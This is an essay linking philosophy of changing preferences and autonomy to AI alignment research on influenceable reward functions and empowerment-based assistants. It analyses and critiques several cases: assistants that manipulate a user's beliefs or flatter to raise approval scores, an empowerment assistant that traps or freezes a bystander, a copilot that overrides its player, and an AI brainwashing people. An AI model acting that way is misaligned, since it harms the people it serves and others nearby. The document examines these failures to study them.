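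The model by Bernheim and colleagues comes closest to explaining how someone moves from divided standards to a settled aim, but it has no helper. A modeller could easily add a mentor who introduces the pupil to a new worldview, helps her become more flexible, or corrects her guess about how much she would enjoy an orchestra. The mentor would then need an objective. If he maximizes how satisfied she will be once she has settled, he will push her into music, because a contented musician scores 10 and a contented doctor scores 8. If he instead maximizes her own formula, which gives weight to her current worldview, that restrains him only as far as her current worldview counts against music. To make him leave the choice to her, the modeller would have to score how she arrived at her worldview, and none of these models contains such a score.

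## Philosophical arguments about acting on, and judging, another's goals

A modeller who writes an objective for the mentor usually assumes that the mentor is guided by his own goals, and that either the mentor's scores or the pupil's are the right ones for judging outcomes. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions, and computer scientists have run into the second again while designing AI assistants.

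### Whose goals guide the helper

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen questioned whether people always act on goals of their own, and distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you help because hearing about torture makes you feel sick. You act from commitment if hearing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

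In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen divided the usual picture of self-interest into three assumptions:

- Self-centred welfare: how well a person's life goes depends only on her own consumption and circumstances.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to make her own life go well.
- Self-goal choice: each of her choices serves only her own goals, whatever they are.

A mother who suffers when her children do violates the first assumption, and one who would give up her own welfare for theirs violates the second. Expected-utility theory allows for both. The third assumption is harder to give up, since a utility function seems to represent the agent's own goals, but Sen thought committed people can violate it too.

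Sen gave an everyday example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sun by the window of a plane when your neighbour asks you to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. You think the game is a waste of time, but you lower the blind. According to Sen, you have let his goal limit how far you pursue yours, without taking up the goal of helping him play. Similarly, a mentor who thinks jazz is a waste of time might move a chemistry lesson so that his pupil can hear a trumpeter.

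Philip Pettit objected in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005) that acting on another person's goals instead of one's own is hard to understand as intentional action. Someone who acts intentionally is trying to bring something about, and whatever she is trying to bring about is her goal. Other people's goals can change hers. If you decide to lower the blind for your neighbour, lowering it becomes your goal, if only for a moment. But on Pettit's view, your neighbour's goals can't replace yours while you are still the one acting. If Pettit is right, the mentor who moves the lesson has a goal of his own, such as respecting his pupil's wishes, and a utility function can score it.

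Schmid (2009), in *Lending a Hand*, answers this kind of objection by accepting that a person's behaviour is normally her own action, but doubting that any explanation of her motives must end in some desire of hers. In his example, the economist Herbert Gintis couldn't find the button that opened the door of a conference building. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks that if someone had asked her why, she would have said "because he couldn't find it", without mentioning any wish to be helpful. She intended to press the button, so the action was hers, but the desire that explains it was Gintis's.

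Schmid also points out that toddlers can work out what someone is trying to do long before they understand that people can have false beliefs. Adults often feel an urge to finish a sentence for someone who is stuck. Seeing another person's goal may therefore be enough to make us act on it, without a further desire to help.

Schmid admits that none of this is conclusive, and one of his own cases shows why. Suppose the passer-by's colleague stood closer to the button, knew how it worked and did nothing. Schmid expects the passer-by to explain the difference by saying that her colleague wasn't paying attention, again without mentioning any desire of her own. But an economist could say that both wanted to help and only she noticed the chance, which explains the difference using identical utility functions and different information.

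The dispute hardly matters for fitting a utility function to the mentor's choices, because the same function fits whether the motive is his own or borrowed. It matters more for explaining those choices. But Schmid's explanation works best for help that is not enabling. Gintis already wanted to get through the door, whereas the pupil has no settled goal for her mentor to borrow. Schmid himself notes that teachers should often resist the urge to help, because children need chances to exercise their own agency. When the pupil asks which career to choose, her immediate goal is to get an answer, which can't explain why the mentor withholds one. His own concern for her independence explains it much better, so Pettit's view seems right here.

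Sen's point may be more useful for describing the pupil. If every action serves the actor's own goals by definition, a girl who applies to medical school only because her father wants her to is pursuing her own goals as much as anyone. The theory then can't represent the difference that an enabling mentor cares about. Schmid treats being the source of one's own motives as an ideal that people can fall short of. He discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. A model of mentoring needs to represent that someone can have a goal and act on it without the goal being truly her own.

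Schmid had earlier defended Sen differently in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), arguing that Pettit's kind of objection holds for individual goals but not for shared ones, which can't be reduced to what each person wants separately. This fits mentoring better than the door example does, because a mentor and pupil can share the goal of working out what the pupil wants to do. But people who share a goal usually both have a say in what counts as reaching it, so the mentor may influence an answer that should be left to the pupil.

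### Whose scores judge the result

Even if the mentor's goal is his own, he has to judge how well he has done. If he judges by the pupil's standards, he has several sets to choose from. Suppose she leans slightly towards medicine now, and that either career would change what she values:

| | Medicine | Music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her present self | 6 | 5 |
| The doctor she might become | 7 | 4 |
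| The musician she might become | 2 | 9 |

Her present self and the future doctor both rank medicine first, but the future musician ranks music first. If each future self scores her own career, music beats medicine 9 to 7. These comparisons involve no disagreement about facts, and expected-utility theory does not determine which row to use.

One response is that her underlying preferences never change, as with the fluoride toothpaste. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, doubts that this covers every case. Someone who doesn't want children may come to love an adopted child more than anything, and it is hard to name anything he wanted most both before and after the change.

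People also favour different selves in different cases. Suppose someone plans to spend five minutes on social media, wants to stay for thirty once she logs on, and afterwards wishes she had stuck to five. Most people would side with the self who made the plan. It is much less obvious that the childless self should overrule the parent. Pettigrew suggests the cases differ because the change in the parent is lasting and comes from a profound change in his life, whereas the temptation ends when she logs off.

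### Choosing without knowing the scores

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person facing such a choice may be unable to fill in the later rows. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description could, and some also change what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. If being a musician is like this, the pupil can't know at seventeen how much she would value it, so she has no score to put into the formula.

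In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew replies that she can treat the score as one more thing she is unsure about. If she thinks her musician self would give music 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, its expected score is 5.8. Her doctor self would give medicine 7, so medicine now scores higher, reversing the earlier verdict. She could base these probabilities on how other people's lives in music have gone.

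Paul thinks that a person who decides in this way leaves out her own point of view on her life. Paul suggests that people facing transformative choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. They would still choose the option with the highest value, but the values would be about discovery. This helps most when only one option is transformative. Both of the pupil's careers would reveal a new self to her, so wanting to discover who she would become doesn't help her choose between them.

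A mentor can reduce this ignorance by arranging for her to spend a week on a hospital ward and a week with an orchestra, although a week is a small sample of a forty-year career. On Paul's account, he can't remove the ignorance by telling her more.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as something like a committee of her past, present and future selves. She scores each outcome by taking a weighted average of the scores her past and present selves give it and the scores her future selves would give it if it happened. She then chooses the option with the highest expected score. This adds a step to expected-utility theory that produces the utility function, and leaves the rest of the theory unchanged.

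Ignore her past for now and give her future self a weight of w:

medicine = 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w

music = 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

Music scores higher when w is above one third. At equal weights, medicine scores 6.5 and music scores 7. Suppose that at ten she scored medicine 9 and music 3. If her ten-year-old self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each, medicine rises to 7.0 and music falls to 6.2. Whether she should become a musician then depends on how much weight her ten-year-old self should get.

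So people must now choose weights instead of a row. This is still progress, because weights allow compromise and make people state how much each self counts. The average also requires a common scale for all the selves, like the one Bernheim and colleagues need in their theory of chosen preferences.

A helper who maximized this average could raise it by changing the future self's preferences. With equal weights, the mentor should support music, which averages 7. But suppose he can brainwash the pupil into becoming a doctor so contented that she would score medicine at 10. If her present self still gives medicine 6, the average is 8, so he would brainwash her. If outcomes include how she came to her career, her present self can object by giving "medicine after brainwashing" a lower score, but this stops him only if that score is below 4.

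Asking for her approval afterwards doesn't work either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocated "nudges" that steer people's choices without removing options, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people are happy with it by their own judgment. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant man to adopt a child. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did and is glad of it. The nudge passes the test because it changed the values he judges by. Pettigrew has since looked for a better test based on weighted averages.

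Another question is whose autonomy the mentor should protect. Suppose the pupil asks him to lock the piano until she has finished her chemistry, knowing that by six o'clock she will want it open. If autonomy belongs to the pupil over her whole life, locking the piano helps her run her life as she wishes. If it belongs to each of her successive selves, locking the piano takes an option away from her six o'clock self at an earlier self's request.

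### Preferences about preferences

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a different way to choose between competing desires. People have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug, he acts against a will he endorses. Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will free, not proposing a rule for making decisions, so his account neither uses expected utility nor conflicts with it.

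Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) showed how decision theory can include preferences about one's own preferences. In his theory, people rank propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so a smoker can rank it below "I prefer abstaining to smoking". This keeps expected utility and only adds to the propositions that people can rank.

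It also lets the pupil say what kind of influence she wants. She could give 8 to wanting music because she tried both careers, and 3 to wanting music because her mentor flattered her. A mentor who maximized those scores would have a reason to arrange the trial and avoid the flattery. This comes much closer to the enabling relation than scoring careers does.

Pettigrew raises two problems for settling conflicts by appeal to preferences about preferences. First, these higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. The man who adopts a child also comes to prefer being someone who values parenthood, so the same question arises about which self's higher-order preferences to consult. Second, it is unclear why the higher-order preferences should win, since a person in conflict could revise what she wants to want instead of what she wants.

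The mentor can avoid some of the trouble by first asking the pupil what kinds of influence she accepts. But her answer at seventeen may already reflect her father's influence. If he has taught her that doubting medicine is a betrayal, she may prefer not to be tempted by music. A mentor who deferred to that preference would never take her to the orchestra.

### Working towards a value one does not yet have

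All of these proposals choose among or combine selves whose values are already complete. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that this leaves out how people acquire values. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love music she doesn't yet enjoy. The student isn't satisfying a taste she already has, and she can't act on her future taste because she doesn't have it yet and only half understands it. Callard thinks she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she is still learning to see. One part of this reason, such as a teacher's praise or a treat for staying awake, appeals to her now, and she expects to grasp the other part fully only later.

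On this view, the student becomes a music lover through months of listening rather than a single decision, and she knows throughout that her present understanding is inadequate. Callard therefore abandons expected utility as an explanation of this kind of change. A defender of utility could predict her enrolment from a strong present preference for becoming someone who loves music. But that explanation treats her as having a clear target, like someone saving for a car, and doesn't explain why she lets the class correct her idea of what she came for.

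This describes what happens to a good pupil better than anything in the table of three selves does. It also gives the mentor a role, because he can set exercises whose point she can't yet see. But it applies most easily to someone who has already picked a direction, and the pupil is still deciding whether to try to become a doctor or a musician. She could aspire to either. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he only half understands what his elders value and work hard to understand it better. To distinguish him from the good pupil, someone has to judge what is worth learning to value.

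### An assistant that can change the scores

The same difficulty appears in formal work on AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a dynamic-reward Markov decision process to describe an assistant whose actions can change how a person evaluates things. As in an assistance game, a parameter θ determines the person's reward function. But here θ covers everything in her state of mind that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods, and it can change at every step. The probability of moving to a new world state and a new θ depends on the current state, the current θ and the assistant's action.

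A person can score any step of a trajectory from any state of mind, including one she wasn't in when she took that step, so the same trajectory has many possible total scores. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every state of mind (θ) that the person could reach.

In the main example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back.

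| Bob's state of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, scored by Bob's view at each moment, an assistant that always leaves him alone earns a total of 30. One that always shows him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The original Bob hates the first step, but his preferences then change and he likes the next two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average score per step would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that adds up moment-by-moment scores will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Over enough steps, the continuing gain outweighs any temporary loss from causing the change.

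### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is then | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, for every step | Rewards any influence that she ends up approving of |
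| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Holds her to early goals, or drives her into a life she will hate |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping her develop better goals than she would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but her goals must develop as they would have without the assistant | Gives up on the same thing and may leave the assistant little to do |
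| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind chosen by the designer | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing its goals may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Often permits only inaction |

Thaler and Sunstein's test would suggest final reward as the objective. This makes manipulating Bob worthwhile even if the assistant acts only once, because the new Bob scores the step at 100, while the old Bob would have scored being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge a chatbot's answers after reading them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering them or hiding information. Systems that recommend videos or posts and learn from clicks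 over time have an objective more like real-time reward.

Maximizing initial reward seems safer, since the assistant gains nothing from the approval of the selves it creates. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep him one, and will change him back if he ever loses interest. The objective also doesn't always preserve the goals it starts from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant serving his initial self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would then score each further step at −10.

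Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait wins a user's attention now but loses her trust later, and only an assistant that plans further ahead will predict that loss.

Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward fail because both use the goals a person would have had without help as the standard, which is a particular problem for mentoring. Suppose a week with an orchestra gave the pupil a new ambition. The natural-shifts objective would give the week no value unless the selves she would have had anyway valued it, and constrained real-time reward would forbid it. Both objectives protect her goals from the helper by giving up the purpose of the enabling relation, which is to help her set her own goals.

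ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most careful of the eight. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, the assistant picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. It could give the pupil a week on a ward if the future doctor and the future musician would both be glad of it. But every showing leaves Bob's original self 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so the assistant must leave him alone. It would also have to do nothing for the pupil if every way of helping her towards one career looked harmful to the self she would have become in the other.

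"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a mentor, since his silence can influence her too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as the baseline. That seems more sensible than silence, but it assumes someone already knows what a good tutor would do.

### What an objective can't settle

Utility functions can still express a good answer. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a score for whole trajectories, including how the person's state of mind changes, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can reproduce it exactly. Each state includes the full history, and the process gives no reward until the end, when it gives the whole score. A modeller who knew how to score every way the pupil might form her goals could therefore write the mentor's objective as an ordinary reward function.

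Adding θ to the state isn't enough to produce that score. If the modeller evaluates each step using the current θ, the result is real-time reward, with all its problems. Otherwise, the modeller still has to specify which θ to use for each evaluation.

Another example shows why a general rule about θ is unlikely to work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Her scores and the way her state of mind changes are the same as Bob's. Many people would favor Diana's preferences after exercise but Bob's original ones, yet a rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

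The obvious reply is that exercise and conspiracy theories change people in different ways, which the model leaves out but a fuller one could include. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer can write a suitable objective for either example alone. They doubt that anyone can do so for an assistant that faces thousands of unforeseen cases, because the designer would have to identify everything relevant to the judgment and get people to report it accurately. They also suggest letting people's reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, which is close to Jeffrey's idea. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

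Later work has mostly refined the question. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks when an AI companion should satisfy its user's present wishes and when it should challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that designers need to understand what caused a change to tell whether it is legitimate. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalizing an assistant does not avoid the problem, because the assistant still targets the user's current preferences.

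Kanwal and Tran go further towards an answer. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real situations, and propose that an assistant pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit is that she must not be too dissatisfied with the whole trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences. A pupil whose mentor brainwashed her into medicine, and who is now glad to be a doctor, would meet this limit as easily as one who chose medicine for herself. Kanwal and Tran therefore need their other limits to rule out the brainwashing, such as those on how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from a baseline. But they leave open how to measure that distance and which baseline to use, and the preferences of a pupil who discovers music in a week with an orchestra may move just as far.

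## Experiments with artificial assistants that widen someone's options

An assistant scored on how well it serves a person's goals can often raise its score by changing those goals. Since 2020, several groups of computer scientists have built assistants that try only to widen a person's options, regardless of what she wants. Most of these assistants maximize some version of empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of an agent's influence. The researchers took this approach mainly because people's goals are hard to infer, and an assistant that infers the wrong goal can get in the way.

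### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for her to move. She heads straight for a goal square. An assistant that can't see the goal can move the blocks one square at a time.

The empowering assistant simulated 1,000 sequences of moves and measured empowerment by the number of different arrangements they ended in. The other assistants kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each as the person moved. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with the goal placed at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

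| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there. The empowering assistant was slower but never got stuck in this way. Similarly, a mentor who is sure that his pupil wants a career in medicine or law will help her faster than one who keeps all her options open, unless she wants a different career, such as music.

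In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used simpler measures, such as the number of states another agent can reach within a set number of steps. They trained a leader to fetch an apple, froze its behaviour, and trained a helper to give the leader as much choice as possible. In one grid, the leader can pass through a door only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch.

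In another grid, the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance, because an agent in a corridor has few places to go next. A mentor with the same defect would talk a pupil out of medical school because it leaves her little free choice for years, even if she wanted to be a doctor. Du and colleagues' method depended even more on how far ahead it looked. It opened the door and kept the corridor clear only when it looked exactly two steps ahead.

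Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a task without movement, in which a helper hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wants only two of the kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper distributed resources at random, and 7% to 8% of the time when it maximized their choice. The failure rate was about the same with a helper trained on their actual preferences.

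For larger games, the researchers measured the leader's choice by how unpredictable its next move was. In one game, the leader could collect an apple only if the helper stood on another side of it, and a helper that maximized this measure did about as well as one rewarded for apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that they did better because the leader's choice changes at every step, while its reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

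Unpredictability is an odd goal to give a helper, though, because it rewards keeping the person undecided. Empowerment has the same problem when a modeller calculates it from the person's actual behaviour. The helpers in these games couldn't earn reward by confusing the leader, because its policy was frozen, so they had to improve its surroundings instead.

### Helping people land a spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested their method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. An artificial copilot could override the player's controls. Its input included the player's last 20 actions but not the location of the flags.

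Each person played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Both copilots earned rewards for successful landings, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus.

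This is good evidence that a little empowerment helps, but not that empowerment is enough, since both copilots were also trained to land. When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps more options open than landing.

The survey results were also mixed. Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. They did clearly agree more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. Some players noticed that it kept the lander steady but reduced their sideways control. It seems to have helped players by taking over part of the flying, which suited them because they all wanted to land.

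### Estimating empowerment from behaviour

Counting or simulating possible futures quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid this by measuring the influence that a person's actions have as she actually behaves, which they call effective empowerment. The helper maximizes the expected value of

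I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where Iₜ is the information that her action at step t carries about the state at some randomly chosen later time. The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead that later time tends to be.

To estimate this, the helper learns from recorded play to tell which later state really followed a given situation and which ones came from other recordings. It learns to do this both with and without seeing the person's action. Comparing the two gives its reward for a step, up to a constant that makes no difference:

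log(probability of the later state, given her action ÷ probability of the later state, without knowing her action)

Suppose a cook steps left, and people who step left there end up at the stove half the time. Someone who didn't see the step would put the chance at a quarter. If the cook does end up at the stove, the ratio of the two probabilities is 2 and the reward is one bit. The helper therefore gains by arranging the kitchen so that the cook's steps affect where the cook ends up, and it never has to work out what the cook is making.

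Myers and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In Du and colleagues' grid, both methods eventually did equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the new method did much better, while the old one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other setting was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where the partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The scores in three kitchens were as follows:

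| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acts at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The rivals were easy to beat, since neither did much better than random actions in any kitchen and both did worse in the cramped one. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than random actions. In one recorded game, the helper followed its partner's lead without inferring a recipe. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

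### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment is related to how well the recipient does by her own standards. Let E be her effective empowerment and J her average reward over all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem can be written as

J ≥ (e/β)·√E

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. The theorem relies on four assumptions:

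- She is roughly rational. The probability that she picks an action is proportional to exp(β × its value to her), so with β = 5.4 an action worth 0.1 more than another is about 1.7 times as likely.
- Her reward function is drawn from a uniform distribution, which favours no state over any other.
- Every state can be reached, given enough time.
- The horizon is long, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.

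With β = 5.4, an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least about 0.1, and quadrupling the empowerment to 0.16 doubles this minimum to 0.2. The actual average reward can be higher than the minimum, so a helper could raise the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 while the person's actual average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, where she ends up depends on her reward function and hardly at all on any single action, so her actions can carry information about the distant future only by carrying information about her reward function. Second, they carry much of that information only if she picks actions that are good by her own standards more often than chance would, which requires her to be earning some reward. Combining this with a limit on how far her choices can depart from randomness gives the inequality.

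The proof connects empowerment to reward through a goal that the recipient already has. If the pupil has no settled goal, her actions can't reveal one, and we can't learn anything useful about her from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the helper can't affect which goal she has.

### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a tool people already use, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often keep writing past the point where they can know what the programmer intends. Ellis and colleagues trained one to write the predictable code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

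The assistant was trained on programs that people had already written. Each program was cut off at a random point, and a language model estimated how likely the actual continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest opening part of that continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8, the assistant suggests the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

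Predictable text carries little information, so, by the definition of empowerment, the programmer loses little influence if someone else writes it. Ellis and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, their rule selects text for which an approximate upper limit on the programmer's empowerment is low. The assistant needs no feedback from people, and the model that estimates the probabilities is not given the problem the programmer is solving.

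In simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. One small assistant trained with this rule more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with its strongest rival. The simulations used a threshold of about 0.8. For a study with real people, Ellis and colleagues lowered it to 0.0625 after a pilot, which allowed longer suggestions.

In that study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions.

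| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), and so are the differences in acceptance and deletion. More participants also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. The study is small, and it doesn't separate the effect of stopping at the right places from the effect of interrupting less. Still, it suggests that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, at least when they know what they are trying to write.

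### When there is someone else in the room

All of these assistants helped either one person or everyone they dealt with. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander. Two simulated people move around a grid, each following a planned route to a goal. Each gets a separate reward and both can stand on the same goal square, so they aren't competing. The assistant tries to empower only one of them, the user.

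In one layout, the user started boxed into a corner beside a narrow hallway. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a position that shut the bystander in the hallway, and it left the box there. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training. Nobody rewarded it for harming the bystander. The same thing happened with four different measures of the user's options.

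Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goals and the keys needed to reach them. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. They trained another assistant for those 106 layouts to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and did not significantly change it in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned less.

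We can't estimate how common the problem is from the 106 layouts, because Yang and colleagues designed the original layout to have a trapped user and a bottleneck, a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. They say the harm can occur even if the user doesn't start out trapped, but only if there is a bottleneck. In the four layouts where the assistant didn't reduce the bystander's empowerment, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't block the hallway with the box.

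A mentor with two pupils and one practice room faces the same problem. If he maximizes the sum of their options, he considers both pupils but can still sacrifice one whenever the other gains more. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula for total power partly to prevent this. Neither approach determines how much help he owes the pupil who asked for it.

### Where the recipients' goals came from

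No recipient in these experiments had to form a goal or decide whether to revise one.

| Experiment | Recipient | Source of the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues, grid | Simulated person | The researchers placed it at random |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 20 people | The rules of the game |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Trained programs | Rewards set by the researchers |
| Myers and colleagues | Simulated people | A goal square, or the rules of the cooking game |
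| Ellis and colleagues, simulation | Language model | Assigned competition problems |
| Ellis and colleagues, user study | 18 people | An assigned Python problem |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated people | Goal squares, moved at random in some versions |

Franzmeyer and colleagues once trained the leader and helper together, so the leader had to learn how to reach the apple while the helper was also learning. The apple remained the leader's goal throughout. In the versions where Yang and colleagues moved the goals, the simulated people walked to the new ones.

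The experiments therefore test whether assistants can help someone pursue a goal that the assistants don't know, and they often can. Of the five things a mentor can do, this is giving the pupil more means for any goal. No one has tested whether the same assistants would help her decide what to aim for.

Ellis and colleagues' study would be fairly easy to adapt. Participants could choose what to build, with or without an assistant, and researchers could compare their choices, how much they explored first, and whether they still cared about the project a month later. The predictable-text rule might do badly here. Its predictions come from what other people have written, so a pupil who types "I want to be a doctor because" could get other applicants' reasons before she has thought of her own. The rule treats predictable text as unimportant, but she may most need to question the predictable answer.

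### Whether more options are nearly enough

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that helping people in this way would be almost all a safe AI needs to do. He starts from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as knowledge, money and health. Someone who plans far enough ahead will spend most of the near future acquiring these, whatever she wants in the end. He concludes that an AI that gives her more of them is doing what she would want, without needing a detailed model of her values. He cites Franzmeyer and colleagues' results as part of his evidence.

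In a reply to a reader, Cannell argues more formally that as the discount factor approaches 1, the plan that maximizes a person's power becomes roughly the same as the plan that maximizes her own values, for a wide range of values. Readers objected that such an AI would have people save resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long horizon favours saving, and suggests adjusting the discount rate and learning people's short-term wants directly, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

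A more serious objection concerns changes in what people want. One reader compared two AIs. The first spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday. The second spends Monday brainwashing that person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday onwards she gathers more resources herself. The reader asked how a formula for empowerment could reward the first AI and penalize the second.

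Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself than to brainwash anyone. This may be true, but the formula would still rank brainwashing higher if it were the more efficient method. In his essay, Cannell accepts that an empowering AI would eventually try to change some aspects of people's minds, and argues that instrumental convergence makes such changes likely to serve their long-term interests. But on that argument, a change is good because it makes people more capable. By the same reasoning, an AI could remove the pupil's interest in music if she would be richer and healthier without it.

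Cannell also thinks that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift anyway, so locking them in would be a mistake. The reader replied that these values determine what kind of future people end up with. Similarly, medicine and music might give the pupil equal wealth and influence, and an empowering helper would then ignore her reasons for preferring one.

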